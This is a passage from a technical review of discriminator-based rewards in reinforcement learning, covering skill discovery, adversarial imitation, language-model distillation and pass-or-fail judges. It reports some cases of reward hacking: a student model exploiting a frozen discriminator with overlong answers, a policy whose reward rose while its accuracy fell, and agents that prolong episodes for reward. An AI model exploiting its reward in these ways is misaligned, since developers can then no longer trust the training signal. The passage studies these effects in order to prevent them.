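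The gap in the bound comes from the discriminator's errors, which on average make behaviour look less distinguishable than it is. If one label always leads to a certain cell and no other label ever does, the true reward for reaching it is 7 bits, but an untrained discriminator may give 0.

The discriminator learns by minimising −log q(y | τ), where y is the label of the episode that produced the trajectory τ. Li and colleagues point out that this loss treats every trajectory as if it identified its label with certainty. If the image shows a 7 but the window crosses only empty background, training still pushes the probability of a 7 towards 1. Strouse and colleagues note that the average loss is lowest when q equals the true probability. Each digit is the label for a tenth of the blank trajectories, so over many of them the pushes balance out, and the loss is lowest when every digit gets 0.10.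 Treating the labels as certain therefore causes no lasting bias if there is enough data, but with few examples a flexible network can memorise chance links between a patch of background and a digit.

Early in skill discovery, almost all trajectories are uninformative in this way. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) describes how a robot at first makes similar movements under different labels, so the discriminator is in effect trained on mislabelled data. The discriminator cannot separate the labels, so the reward does not push the policy to make its movements differ. The paper calls this a "dead loop".

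### Pessimistic exploration

The loop can also stall after the agent has learned some skills. Suppose several labels lead reliably to different cells in the first room and earn almost 7 bits each. In one episode the agent enters the second room, where the discriminator has no training data. The discriminator gives the correct label a probability of about 1/128 or less, so the reward is about zero or negative. The update then makes the agent less likely to return, even though more visits would train the discriminator and even if that cell would have made a perfect skill. Strouse and colleagues call this pessimistic exploration.

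They trace it to two kinds of uncertainty that the reward does not distinguish, because it is low in both cases. The discriminator can be unsure because several skills end in the same place, in which case the policy needs to change. It can also be unsure because it has too little data about a place, in which case the agent should go there more often.

Li and colleagues saw similar behaviour outside skill discovery. In their counting-task examples, the robot trained on the logarithmic reward stopped before it had seen enough of the table, and in the digit task some searches missed informative parts of the digit. These few examples do not show how common the problem was.

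DISDAIN, the remedy that Strouse and colleagues propose, trains N discriminators from different starting weights and rewards the agent for their disagreement:

bonus = H[ (1/N) Σ qᵢ ] − (1/N) Σ H[ qᵢ ]

Here qᵢ is the probability distribution over labels from discriminator i, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the separate predictions. Suppose there are two discriminators and two labels. If one discriminator gives the labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average prediction is even and has an entropy of 1 bit. Each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the bonus is 0.53 bits. If both discriminators give 0.5 and 0.5 because the two skills overlap, both terms are 1 bit and the bonus is zero. The bonus would also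 be zero in a new cell if every untrained discriminator spread its probability evenly, so the method needs discriminators that extrapolate differently.

The policy receives the usual reward, calculated from the discriminators' average prediction, plus the bonus times a weight. As the discriminators train on more data from a cell, their predictions converge and the bonus disappears.

In the four-room grid, agents without a bonus learned no more than 30 skills and barely left the first room. With DISDAIN, they explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, around 90 in the best runs. These results cover the top 10 of 20 runs for each method. An ensemble without the bonus helped only a little. A simple bonus for cells where the agent had rarely ended worked about as well as DISDAIN, so the results on this small grid do not show that disagreement is the better signal.

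Counting visits is impractical when the agent sees images, because almost every image is new. So Strouse and colleagues also tested DISDAIN with 40 discriminators on 57 Atari games, and it increased the number of skills across the set. Random network distillation, a common exploration bonus for large environments, did not help at any weight they tested. They suggest that it suits fixed rewards, whereas the skill reward changes whenever the discriminator does.

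*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) points out that in DISDAIN, the first skills to reach a new area eliminate the bonus there, because their visits train all the discriminators. Skills that are still near the start then get no extra reward for going there. Li and colleagues later learned almost as many skills as DISDAIN in the four rooms with a single discriminator, by changing the function that turns its probability into a reward.

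### Label errors in adversarial imitation

In imitation learning, the agent learns from recordings of an expert. Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a discriminator to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's and rewards the agent for behaviour that resembles the expert's. GAIL labels all expert data positive and all agent data negative.

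If the aim is to complete a task, these labels become less accurate as the agent improves. They are nearly all correct at first, because the agent almost always fails. With equal amounts of expert and agent data, a third of all successes are mislabeled once the agent succeeds in half its attempts, and half are mislabeled once it always succeeds.

Like other one-sided label errors, these would still leave successes ranked above failures if the discriminator could detect only success or failure. When the agent succeeds half the time, a success would score 0.67 instead of 1, and a failure would still score 0. A real discriminator can also use other features. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that it comes to rely on irrelevant details such as lighting, because these still separate the two sources when the behaviour no longer does. The agent's successful attempts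 then earn a low reward because these details mark them as the agent's.

Their correction treats the agent's data as unlabelled. Let η be the share of it that shows success. Let L₁ be the average loss on a set of data when the label is "success", and L₀ the average loss when the label is "failure". The agent's data mixes successes and failures, so

L₀(agent) = η L₀(successes) + (1 − η) L₀(failures)

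The expert's demonstrations can stand in for the agent's successes. Rearranging then gives the loss on failures without anyone having to identify them:

(1 − η) L₀(failures) = L₀(agent) − η L₀(expert)

Suppose half the agent's attempts succeed, and the discriminator gives every success a probability of 0.9 and every failure 0.1. Labelling all the agent's data as failure gives an average loss of 1.204. Subtracting 0.5 × 2.303 = 1.151 removes the penalty for recognising the agent's successes and leaves 0.053, the contribution of the real failures.

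The full loss is

η L₁(expert) + max( −β, L₀(agent) − η L₀(expert) )

where β is zero or a small tolerance. The limit is necessary because the true loss on failures cannot be negative, but a network that memorises the demonstrations can push the estimate below zero.

Xu and Denil tested the method on a simulated walker and a robot arm, using discriminators that worked from images. On the walker, all versions came close to the expert's performance. When the arm had to lift an object, GAIL without data augmentation learned nothing useful. GAIL with heavy augmentation improved, but the corrected version learned faster and came close to the expert. On a harder stacking task, the corrected version did much better than the others but did not reach the expert's level.

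As the GAIL agent improved at lifting, its discriminator classified fewer and fewer of the expert recordings held out of training as success, although it still recognised the ones it had trained on. The corrected discriminator recognised both sets throughout.

The correction depends on knowing η. When η was set too low, the discriminator classified everything as failure, and when it was set too high, everything as success. A value of 0.5 worked best for lifting. Xu and Denil acknowledge that the true value rises during training, so any fixed value must be wrong for much of it. The subtraction also assumes that the agent's successes look like the expert's. The corrected version still beat GAIL in one test where they looked different because the agent's scenes contained distractor objects of other shapes.

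### Regularisation and reward form

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated robotics tasks, varying over 50 design choices. Regularisation, which limits how closely the discriminator can fit its training data, made little difference on the four easiest tasks but mattered more on the hard ones. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input, was the best method overall. Dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, were only slightly worse.

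The positive-unlabelled correction did better than spectral normalisation on both tasks with human demonstrations, though it was not the best method overall. Both the correction and training with no regularisation worked best when the discriminator's learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's. Training the discriminator slowly probably limits overfitting by itself.

The study also compared functions for turning the discriminator's output into a reward. In the table, D is the probability that the behaviour is the expert's.

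| Reward | D = 0.10 | D = 0.50 | D = 0.90 | D = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D), used in GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| ln D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D), used in AIRL | −2.20 | 0.00 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

The GAIL reward magnifies errors in D when D is close to 1, ln D magnifies them when D is close to 0, and the AIRL reward does both. The FAIRL reward contains an exponential and is far more sensitive. It falls from −19.8 to −455 as D rises from 0.90 to 0.99. FAIRL performed much worse than the other three, and limiting the size of its reward helped considerably. The same limit helped the GAIL reward slightly and did not help ln D or the AIRL reward.

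The sign of the reward also affects what the agent learns. In half the tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls or drops an object. The GAIL reward is always positive, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode, whether or not it moves like the expert. The ln D reward is always negative, so the agent gains by ending the episode early. The GAIL reward did much better than the others on these tasks until Orsini and colleagues added an absorbing state, an artificial end state that removes the advantage of longer or shorter episodes. Much of its earlier lead therefore came from favoring longer episodes.

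With the absorbing state, the AIRL reward worked best on demonstrations by trained agents, and the GAIL reward worked best on demonstrations by people. The result for human demonstrations is tentative because only two tasks had them.

Orsini and colleagues found that starting with a good policy helped surprisingly little. They first trained some agents to copy the expert's actions directly, but the agents' performance usually dropped quickly once adversarial training began. The discriminator and the network that estimates future rewards still had random weights, and their errors undid what the policy had learned.

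### Reward models trained alongside language models

Language-model developers have run into the same problem. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only its text. Their method, GAD, trains a discriminator to score GPT-5-Chat's answer to each prompt above the smaller model's. The discriminator's score for the smaller model's answer is the reward for GRPO.

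Before the adversarial stage, the student and the discriminator both warm up by training on the teacher's answers for one epoch. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, GAD scored 50.8 on the main test, judged by GPT-4o, compared with 49.2 for a student that only copied the teacher's answers. Without the discriminator's warm-up, GAD scored 49.0, so the adversarial stage gave no improvement over copying. This fits Orsini and colleagues' finding that a good initial policy is of little use with an untrained discriminator. Skipping the student's warm-up lowered the score less, to 49.7.

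Chi and colleagues also trained a discriminator on a frozen student's answers, then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward for a new student. After about 300 steps, the new student was exploiting the discriminator's errors with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. This did not happen with the jointly trained discriminator over thousands of steps. Joint training makes the reward less steady but lets the discriminator learn to reject answers the policy has started using to exploit its errors.

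However, a discriminator trained only on the student's latest answers can lose its ability to detect old failures. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) replaced half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training, while GRPO still used only new answers. They prove that the ideal score for an answer is the logarithm of a ratio, its probability under the teacher over its probability in the student data, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so the choice of student data changes the reward.

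For example, suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The ideal score of A is 2.77 above that of B. If earlier students gave the two answers equally often, mixing in an equal amount of their data reduces the gap to 2.01. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this change if there were only two possible answers, but with more answers the relative sizes of the gaps between scores also change.

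With discriminator compute held equal, adding the older comparisons raised average results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. The discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once during training with them and six times without them. Orsini and colleagues had likewise found in robotics that drawing the agent's examples from the largest possible store of past behaviour worked best. Old examples bias the score, so they help only if they reduce its random error by more than the bias they add.

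Labels based on the source of an answer are correct if the goal is to imitate the teacher, but they can be wrong if the goal is to solve problems. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that such labels teach the discriminator to recognise style. It therefore labels the policy's solutions as positive when their answers match the expert's, and adds expert solutions with deliberate errors to the negative set. Some labels remain wrong because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

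*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also bases its labels on correctness. Its reward model compares a solution to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. At each step, a rule-based checker selects one of the policy's correct solutions, and an assistant language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. The reward model learns to score the original above the rewritten version. In a test of the checker, 96% of the solutions it accepted were right, although it accepted only 63% of the right ones. The checker must also reject the rewritten version, but this is a weaker safeguard, because 28% of the solutions it rejected in that test were right.

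The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The 29.2% figure is the mean of the five published scores. The paper reports 38.91%, which does not match those scores. With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 while its accuracy fell. Under Cooper, the reward stayed near 0.5.

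Updating the reward model prevented the collapse, but Cooper gained only about half a point over the checker that supplied its labels. The reward model's accuracy on a separate test stayed at about 89.7% throughout training. The updates therefore seem to have corrected errors that the current policy could exploit, without making the model more accurate in general.

Other systems control when the learned reward takes effect. *ARCO* (2026) trains an agent on the final outcome alone for the first few epochs so that its evaluator can catch up. It also penalises both models for drifting too far. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) phases in a reward based on the agent's own written guidance and later phases it out. Two other systems train a model to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer. *EvoLM* (2026) alternates between updating the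 rubric writer and the policy, which produced a better policy than training the rubric writer first and then freezing it. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) switches to training the rubric writer when the rewards stop separating good answers from bad ones, and returns to the policy when the rubrics stop improving.

The feedback is most direct when one model supplies both the answers and the rewards. TTRL, for example, rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, so when the majority is wrong, training makes the wrong answer more common. *Co-RL* (2026) instead has two different models supply each other's rewards. At the end of training, both models were about 22 percentage points more accurate on MATH-500 than with TTRL.

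Sharing parameters between the two roles may cause problems even when the reward is accurate. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, trained one set of added weights to write programs, repair failed ones and choose the better of two. After five rounds, the model's KL divergence from its starting point was 34 times that of a model trained only to write programs. Between the first and sixth rounds, the jointly trained model's pass rate rose from 59.3% to 69.6% on the training problems but fell from 79.9% to 77.4% on HumanEval.

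Unit tests supplied the reward in this experiment, so a noisy judge cannot have caused the decline. Most of the extra training was on repairing programs, with only a small weight on comparing them, so we can infer little from the result about learning to judge. The evidence is also weak because each method was run only once, and after five rounds their HumanEval scores differed by 2.6 percentage points, or about four of its 164 problems.

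## Linear and clipped rewards for a discriminator still in training

Developers can also change the function that converts the discriminator's probability into a reward, without changing how they train the discriminator. Li and colleagues replace the usual logarithm with a linear function and set negative rewards to zero. Li's doctoral thesis, *Active Vision for Embodied Agents Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), includes this work and derives how each function passes the discriminator's errors on to the policy.

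### How an error reaches the reward

Let q be the probability that the discriminator gives the correct label, p* the probability that an ideal discriminator would give it, and p(y) the label's prior probability. For any increasing function g, the reward is

r = g(q) − g(p(y))

Choosing g(x) = ln x gives the logarithmic reward, and g(x) = x gives the linear one, q − p(y). If the discriminator is off by δ, so that q = p* + δ, the reward is off by g(p* + δ) − g(p*). A second-order Taylor expansion approximates this as

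g′(p*) δ + ½ g″(p*) δ²

where g′ is the slope of the function and g″ is its curvature. Averaging over many errors gives the bias of the reward,

g′(p*) E[δ] + ½ g″(p*) E[δ²]

and its variance is approximately

g′(p*)² V[δ] + ¼ g″(p*)² V[δ²] + g′(p*) g″(p*) Cov[δ, δ²]

If the errors are symmetric around zero, E[δ] and the covariance of δ and δ² are both zero. The linear reward has a slope of 1 and no curvature, so its bias is zero and its variance is V[δ]. The logarithm has a slope of 1/p* and a curvature of −1/p*², so its bias is −E[δ²]/(2p*²) and its variance is V[δ]/p*² + V[δ²]/(4p*⁴). Both grow quickly in magnitude as p* approaches zero.

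The bias is negative because the logarithm is steeper below p* than above it. If the ideal probability is 0.10 and errors of +0.05 and −0.05 are equally likely, the overestimate raises the logarithm by 0.41 and the underestimate lowers it by 0.69, so the average error in the logarithm is −0.14. The Taylor formula gives −0.125, which is less accurate because an error of 0.05 is large compared with 0.10. The table gives exact values for the same errors at three ideal probabilities.

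| Ideal probability | Logarithmic: bias | Logarithmic: standard deviation | Linear: bias | Linear: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.14 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | −0.005 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | −0.002 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.05 |

Li checked whether the errors are symmetric by comparing a developing discriminator with a finished one on 1,000 test samples from the digit task, at four points in training. The average difference was close to zero each time, and the differences were nearly symmetric except at the very start. The thesis assumes that the other tasks behave similarly.

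This check is weaker than the derivation requires because it pools all the searches, while the formulas hold the ideal probability fixed. A discriminator that gives every digit 0.10 underestimates the ideal probability on clear views and overestimates it on misleading ones, and these errors can cancel in the pooled average. If the ideal probability for a clear view is 0.90, the error is −0.80 every time, and the linear reward contains the full error. Skill discovery has the same problem whenever an agent first reaches a new cell, and no choice of g can supply information that the discriminator hasn't yet learned.

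### The clipped linear reward

The clipped linear reward is

r = max(q − p(y), 0)

An ideal discriminator gives the true label at least its prior probability on average, but not in every case. If the window has covered the part of a 4 that looks like a 9, it might give the 4 a probability of only 0.05. The correct linear reward is then −0.05, but the clipped reward is 0, the same as for a search that found only background.

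Strouse and colleagues had already clipped the logarithmic reward in their skill-discovery work, and at first they justified this theoretically. Mutual information is never negative, so replacing a negative average reward with zero would tighten the lower bound. But they clipped the reward for each episode, not the average, so the result can exceed the true mutual information. They later withdrew the argument and called clipping a heuristic.

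For example, suppose two labels are equally likely and a perfect discriminator assigns probability 0.90 to one and 0.10 to the other. The average logarithmic reward is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.37, which is the true information. With clipping, the second term becomes zero and the average rises to 0.53.

### What the linear reward maximises

Changing g also changes the quantity that the policy maximises. With an ideal discriminator, the logarithmic reward maximises Shannon's mutual information. Li shows that the linear reward maximises a related measure, χ² mutual information, which replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the χ² divergence:

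I_χ²(y; τ) = E[ p(y | τ)/p(y) − 1 ]

If there are K equally likely labels, p(y) is 1/K, so the expression becomes K times the average of p(y | τ) − p(y). Since K is constant, maximising the linear reward also maximises the χ² information.

The equivalence doesn't hold exactly in the counting task. The simulator draws a number of objects, up to six, and then picks the number of target objects uniformly between zero and that total. By my calculation from these rules, a count of zero should be about eight times as common as a count of six. An exact χ² reward would divide by p(y) and so give rare counts more weight than the linear reward does.

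Discriminator errors can also raise the average linear reward, whereas they can only lower the average logarithmic one. Suppose the ideal probabilities of two labels, given the evidence, are 0.6 and 0.4, and an overconfident discriminator gives them 1 and 0. The average logarithmic reward is then minus infinity, but the average linear reward, which is the average probability given to the correct label, is 0.60. The ideal discriminator's average would be 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The excess of 0.08 weakens the policy's incentive to find better evidence.

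A reward can be sensitive to noise even when the divergence it comes from is robust to it. Wei and Liu (2020), in *When Optimizing f-divergence is Robust with Label Noise*, studied classifiers that learn by maximising a divergence between their predictions and noisy labels. They proved that label noise does not change the best classifier under total variation, while for the χ² divergence this holds only under certain conditions. But when labels are equally likely, the reward derived from total variation is max(1 − p(y)/q, 0). Where q is above the prior p(y), the slope of this reward at q = 0.10 is 25 times its slope at q = 0.50, compared with 5 times for the logarithm. It would therefore magnify the discriminator's errors at low probabilities, relative to those at higher ones, even more than the logarithm does.

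### Replacing the discriminator with a finished one

The most direct evidence that discriminator noise harms the policy comes from a substitution experiment on the digit task. Li first trained a policy and its discriminator until they converged, froze the discriminator, and used it to compute the rewards for a new policy. In the comparison runs, the rewards came from the developing discriminator as usual. (The paper and the thesis call this "reward hacking", though it has nothing to do with a policy exploiting its reward.)

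The experiment compared three rewards: clipped linear, clipped logarithmic, and an accuracy reward of 1 when the discriminator's most probable label is correct and 0 otherwise. All three produced similar learning curves with the fully trained discriminator. When the discriminator was still in training, the logarithmic and accuracy rewards led to slower learning and lower accuracy, while the learning curve for the clipped linear reward changed much less.

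The linear reward did better with the discriminator still in training but not with the finished one, so its advantage seems to come from how it handles an unfinished discriminator, not from being a better objective for this task. However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of random errors from that of a changing reward, because freezing the discriminator removes both. The finished discriminator is also only a stand-in for an ideal one, since it learned from the searches of the policy it was trained alongside.

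The discriminator's errors also had a smaller mean and variance when the policy trained on the clipped linear reward instead of the logarithmic reward. Better rewards apparently led to more informative searches, which gave the discriminator better training data.

Li also tested nine functions on the digit task, all clipped at the prior of 0.10: x, ln x, eˣ, x², x³, x⁶, and the square, cube and sixth roots. The linear function did best, functions with a similar shape generally did well, and ln x and x⁶ did worst. The table compares five of them. Only the changes along a row matter, because multiplying a function by a constant acts much like changing the learning rate.

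| Function | Slope at 0.10 | Slope at 0.50 | Slope at 0.90 | Share of the maximum reward at q = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln x | 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 70% |
| √x | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 57% |
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 44% |
| x² | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 | 24% |
| x⁶ | 0.00006 | 0.19 | 3.5 | 2% |

The thesis explains the result as a trade-off between damping noise and passing on information. At low probabilities, both errors and real progress have almost no effect on the x⁶ reward. A search that raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.50 earns only 2% of the maximum, so a beginner gets almost no guidance. x⁶ reduces noise only at low probabilities, although the thesis credits it with low noise in general. At 0.90, it magnifies an error three and a half times as much as the linear function does.

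### Results on the three tasks

In the main comparisons, Li trained with each reward using three random seeds. The thesis reports most of the results as learning curves, without final scores.

On the digit task, the clipped linear reward gave the fastest learning and the highest accuracy, both for a policy that always makes 18 moves and for one that can stop earlier. Results also varied little across the three runs. On the counting task, the same reward again gave the fastest learning and the highest final accuracy. In one example from that task, the robot trained on the accuracy reward did not move and guessed from its first view.

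The difference was largest in skill discovery. With the clipped logarithmic reward, the agent mainly explored the first of the four rooms, whereas with the clipped linear reward it reached all four and learned almost as many skills as with DISDAIN. The linear reward saves only a modest amount of computation here, because DISDAIN needs just two discriminators on this small grid. It also avoids tuning the bonus weight and learning separate value estimates for the bonus. But Strouse and colleagues found that DISDAIN increased the number of skills on 52 of the 57 Atari games they tested, and Li and colleagues did not test the linear reward on any of those games.

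The skill count is calculated from the average logarithmic reward, so it depends on the discriminator's own predictions and is less objective than accuracy on labelled images. It shouldn't favour the linear reward, though, because discriminator errors tend to make the count too low. The agent trained on the logarithmic reward scored much lower, even though it was optimising nearly the same quantity as the count. The maps of the cells each agent reached also support the result. The count cannot reach 103, the number of accessible cells, because with 128 labels at least 25 cells have to hold two labels each, which limits the count to about 98.

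The comparisons used the clipped version of both rewards. Li also measured what clipping contributed on its own.

| Task | Effect of clipping the linear reward | Effect of clipping the logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 18 moves | about 1% higher accuracy | almost none |
| Digits, policy can stop earlier | about 1.5% higher accuracy | almost none |
| Skill discovery | about 23 more skills | about 1.5 more skills |
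| Object counting | almost none | about 3.5% lower accuracy |

Clipping therefore weakened the logarithmic baseline on the counting task. The linear reward's lead there would be about 3.5% smaller if the logarithm were not clipped.

The roughly 23 extra skills are hard to explain by the amount of noise that clipping removes. With 128 labels, the prior is 0.0078, so the linear reward ranges from −0.0078 to 0.99, and clipping removes a penalty of less than 1% of the maximum reward. Removing the logarithmic penalty, which is unbounded, added only 1.5 skills. With only three seeds, part of the difference could be chance. If one run stalled at 30 skills while the other two reached 90, the average would fall to 70.

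### Where the gain comes from

The lower variance of the linear reward doesn't by itself explain why it works better. Suppose two searches have ideal probabilities of 0.30 and 0.32, and the discriminator's errors are about 0.01. Any smooth reward function multiplies both the difference and the errors by nearly the same slope, so the difference remains about twice as large as the errors. Multiplying the linear reward by 10 would raise its variance a hundredfold without making it less informative. In the digit and counting tasks, this scaling would also have little effect on the size of the updates, because Li trained those models with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients.

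To first order, then, g scales the signal and the noise by the same factor, so any benefit must come from the second-order bias or from differences in slope between trajectories.

The second effect is easiest to see when good and bad searches share a batch. Suppose two searches have ideal probabilities of 0.10 and 0.50, each with an error of ±0.05. Their logarithmic rewards differ by 1.61, and the noise is 34% of that difference (0.55) on the poor search but only 6% on the good one. Their linear rewards differ by 0.40, and the noise is 12.5% of that difference (0.05) on both. The linear reward should therefore help most early in training, when most searches are poor, and could be slightly noisier than the logarithmic reward once most of them are good.

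The bias matters when the discriminator is less certain about some trajectories than others. Suppose two searches have the same ideal probability of 0.10, but the discriminator's errors are ±0.01 on the familiar search and ±0.08 on the unfamiliar one. The logarithmic reward is then biased by −0.005 for the familiar search and −0.51 for the unfamiliar one, so the policy would learn to avoid the unfamiliar search even though it is just as informative. The linear reward has the same expected value for both, as long as the errors average out to zero.

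This downward bias applies to the unclipped logarithm, but the main comparisons used a clipped one. Clipping removes the negative rewards and keeps the positive ones, which creates an upward bias. When the ideal probability equals the prior of 0.10 and the errors are ±0.05, the clipped linear reward is 0.05 half the time and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.025, even though the search contains no information. The clipped logarithmic reward averages 0.20. As a share of the maximum reward, the upward bias is 2.8% for the linear function and 8.8% for the logarithm. The linear reward is still better, but because it over-rewards uninformative searches less, not because it avoids the logarithm's downward bias.

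The upward bias from clipping might sometimes help exploration. Larger errors raise the average clipped reward, so the policy gets a small bonus for trajectories on which the discriminator is unreliable. This bonus shrinks as the discriminator learns, much like DISDAIN's, but unlike DISDAIN's it does not distinguish a new cell from one where the discriminator's predictions keep fluctuating for some other reason.

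*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that rewards that are too high can do more harm than rewards that are too low. The paper used vision-language models to reward agents in games for following written instructions. In a comparison using simulated reward models, false-positive errors lowered the agents' final scores more than false-negative errors did. The vision-language models often rewarded behaviour that only resembled what the instruction described, such as completing the first half of a task or doing the steps in the wrong order.

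Huang and colleagues trained their reward models beforehand, so the agent could keep finding the same false positives. In joint training, the discriminator keeps learning from the policy's latest trajectories and their true labels, which should correct many upward errors before the policy can rely on them. Clipping from below is therefore riskier with a fixed discriminator than with one that is still learning.

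Another explanation, from skill discovery, doesn't involve noise. Suppose two labels lead to the same cell and a perfect discriminator gives each a probability of 0.5. Each label earns 6 of a possible 7 bits under the logarithmic reward, or 86% of the maximum, but only about 50% under the linear reward. The agent therefore gains much more under the linear reward by moving one of the labels to an empty cell, and the old, shared cell is less attractive compared with exploring.

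If every label leads reliably to one cell, the probabilities of all labels that share a cell add up to 1. Their sum over all 128 labels therefore equals the number of different cells the agent has learned to reach, so maximising the linear reward directly maximises that number. This explanation fits the large gain in skill discovery at least as well as the noise argument does.

The substitution experiment covered only the digit task, so it could not distinguish the two explanations. Repeating it for skills would be awkward because a finished skill discriminator already assigns each label to a cell, so a new agent would only have to reach goals that an earlier agent had chosen.

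### Later uses of discriminator rewards

No independent test of the clipped linear reward appears to have been published, and recent systems mostly keep the logarithm. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026), for example, uses several discriminators, each for a different part of the robot's observations, but still builds the reward on ln q − ln p(y). Other work has changed the objective more radically. According to *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026), one line of research replaced mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart the states reached by different skills are, because mutual information can leave much of the environment unexplored.

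Imitation learning also still uses logarithmic rewards. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses ln D, where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a language model's answer came from the expert. The discriminator is a logistic model of eight features, such as the answer's length and helpfulness ratings, so it is less able to memorise individual answers than a large network.

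*TAD* (2026), a method for training a small robot policy to imitate a larger one, uses the reward ln D − ln(1 − D). To steady the discriminator, it keeps the last four batches of the small policy's behaviour for training and softens the labels from 1 and 0 to 0.9 and 0.1. An ideal discriminator trained on these labels would give only probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, which would keep the reward between −2.2 and 2.2. Softening the labels limits extreme rewards without changing the reward function, although an imperfect discriminator can still exceed these limits.

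Clipping is more common than the linear function. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which trains a discriminator alongside a language model, clips each token's reward at both a lower and an upper limit. This limits large errors in both directions, while the clipped linear reward limits only downward ones. The exact limit may not matter much. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), where a discriminator's output adjusts the reward, making the clipping limit ten times smaller or larger had little effect on the true reward in four environments.

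*Extrinsicaly Rewarded Soft Q Imitation Learning with Discriminator* (2024) uses a linear reward, D/2. This reward was chosen to stay close to an earlier method that gave the expert's actions a reward of 1 and the agent's a reward of 0, so its use is little evidence of whether linear rewards resist noise.

The logarithm is harder to replace when the policy has to match a particular distribution. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) trains image generators with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. With the penalty at its standard strength, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r), where r is the reward. If r is the logarithm of the ratio of target probability to reference probability, the reference probability cancels and the best policy matches the target distribution exactly.

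Suppose the reference model produces two kinds of image equally often, but the target is 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second. An ideal discriminator's output D, the probability that an image came from the target, is 0.62 for the first kind and 0.29 for the second. The logarithmic reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), leads to the correct 80%. If D itself is the reward, the best policy produces the first kind only 58% of the time, even though the discriminator makes no errors. A weaker penalty for departing from the reference model could restore the 80% here, but with many kinds of image, no single penalty strength would generally restore all the proportions.

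## Random errors in a pass-or-fail reward

When a judge only passes or fails answers, changing the two reward values cannot reduce the harm from its errors, because group normalisation cancels the change. The harm depends on how often the judge errs and how its errors are distributed within a group.

### How J scales the reward

Let r* be the true reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer passes with probability 1 − FNR and a wrong one with probability FPR, so the average reward the policy receives is

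FPR + J·r*

This is the earlier formula for an annotator with unequal error rates, with the judge in the annotator's place. Subtracting the group's mean removes the FPR term, as Gupta and Joshi note, and leaves J as the average gap between right and wrong answers. An algorithm that only subtracts the mean, such as Dr. GRPO, therefore makes J times the update that a perfect judge would produce, on average. (A designer who knows both error rates can undo the scaling with a surrogate reward.)

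GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change too. Let u be the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly. An answer then passes with probability

q = 1 − FNR − J·u

and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. For the earlier hundred answers, u is 0.60, q is 0.38 and σ is 0.485, so the gap is 1.44. A perfect judge would give 2.04.

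### A policy with two outcomes

Rad and colleagues turn this gap into an equation for how the policy changes on one prompt. In the simplest version, the policy gives either a right or a wrong answer, and one parameter z sets the probability of the wrong one:

u = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The gradient of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − u for a wrong answer and −u for a right one. Weighting each by its probability and its average advantage gives the expected change in z, up to the learning rate η:

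u(1 − u)·A_wrong − u(1 − u)·A_right = −u(1 − u)·J/σ

A small change in z changes u by u(1 − u) times as much. Treating training steps as continuous time t, the equation is

du/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [u(1 − u)]²

Every factor except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction of the expected change. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards 0 from any starting point between 0 and 1. If J is negative, the share rises towards 1, and training makes the policy worse. If J is zero, the expected change is zero and the policy moves only because of random sampling. These random movements shrink in proportion to 1/√G, where G is the group size.

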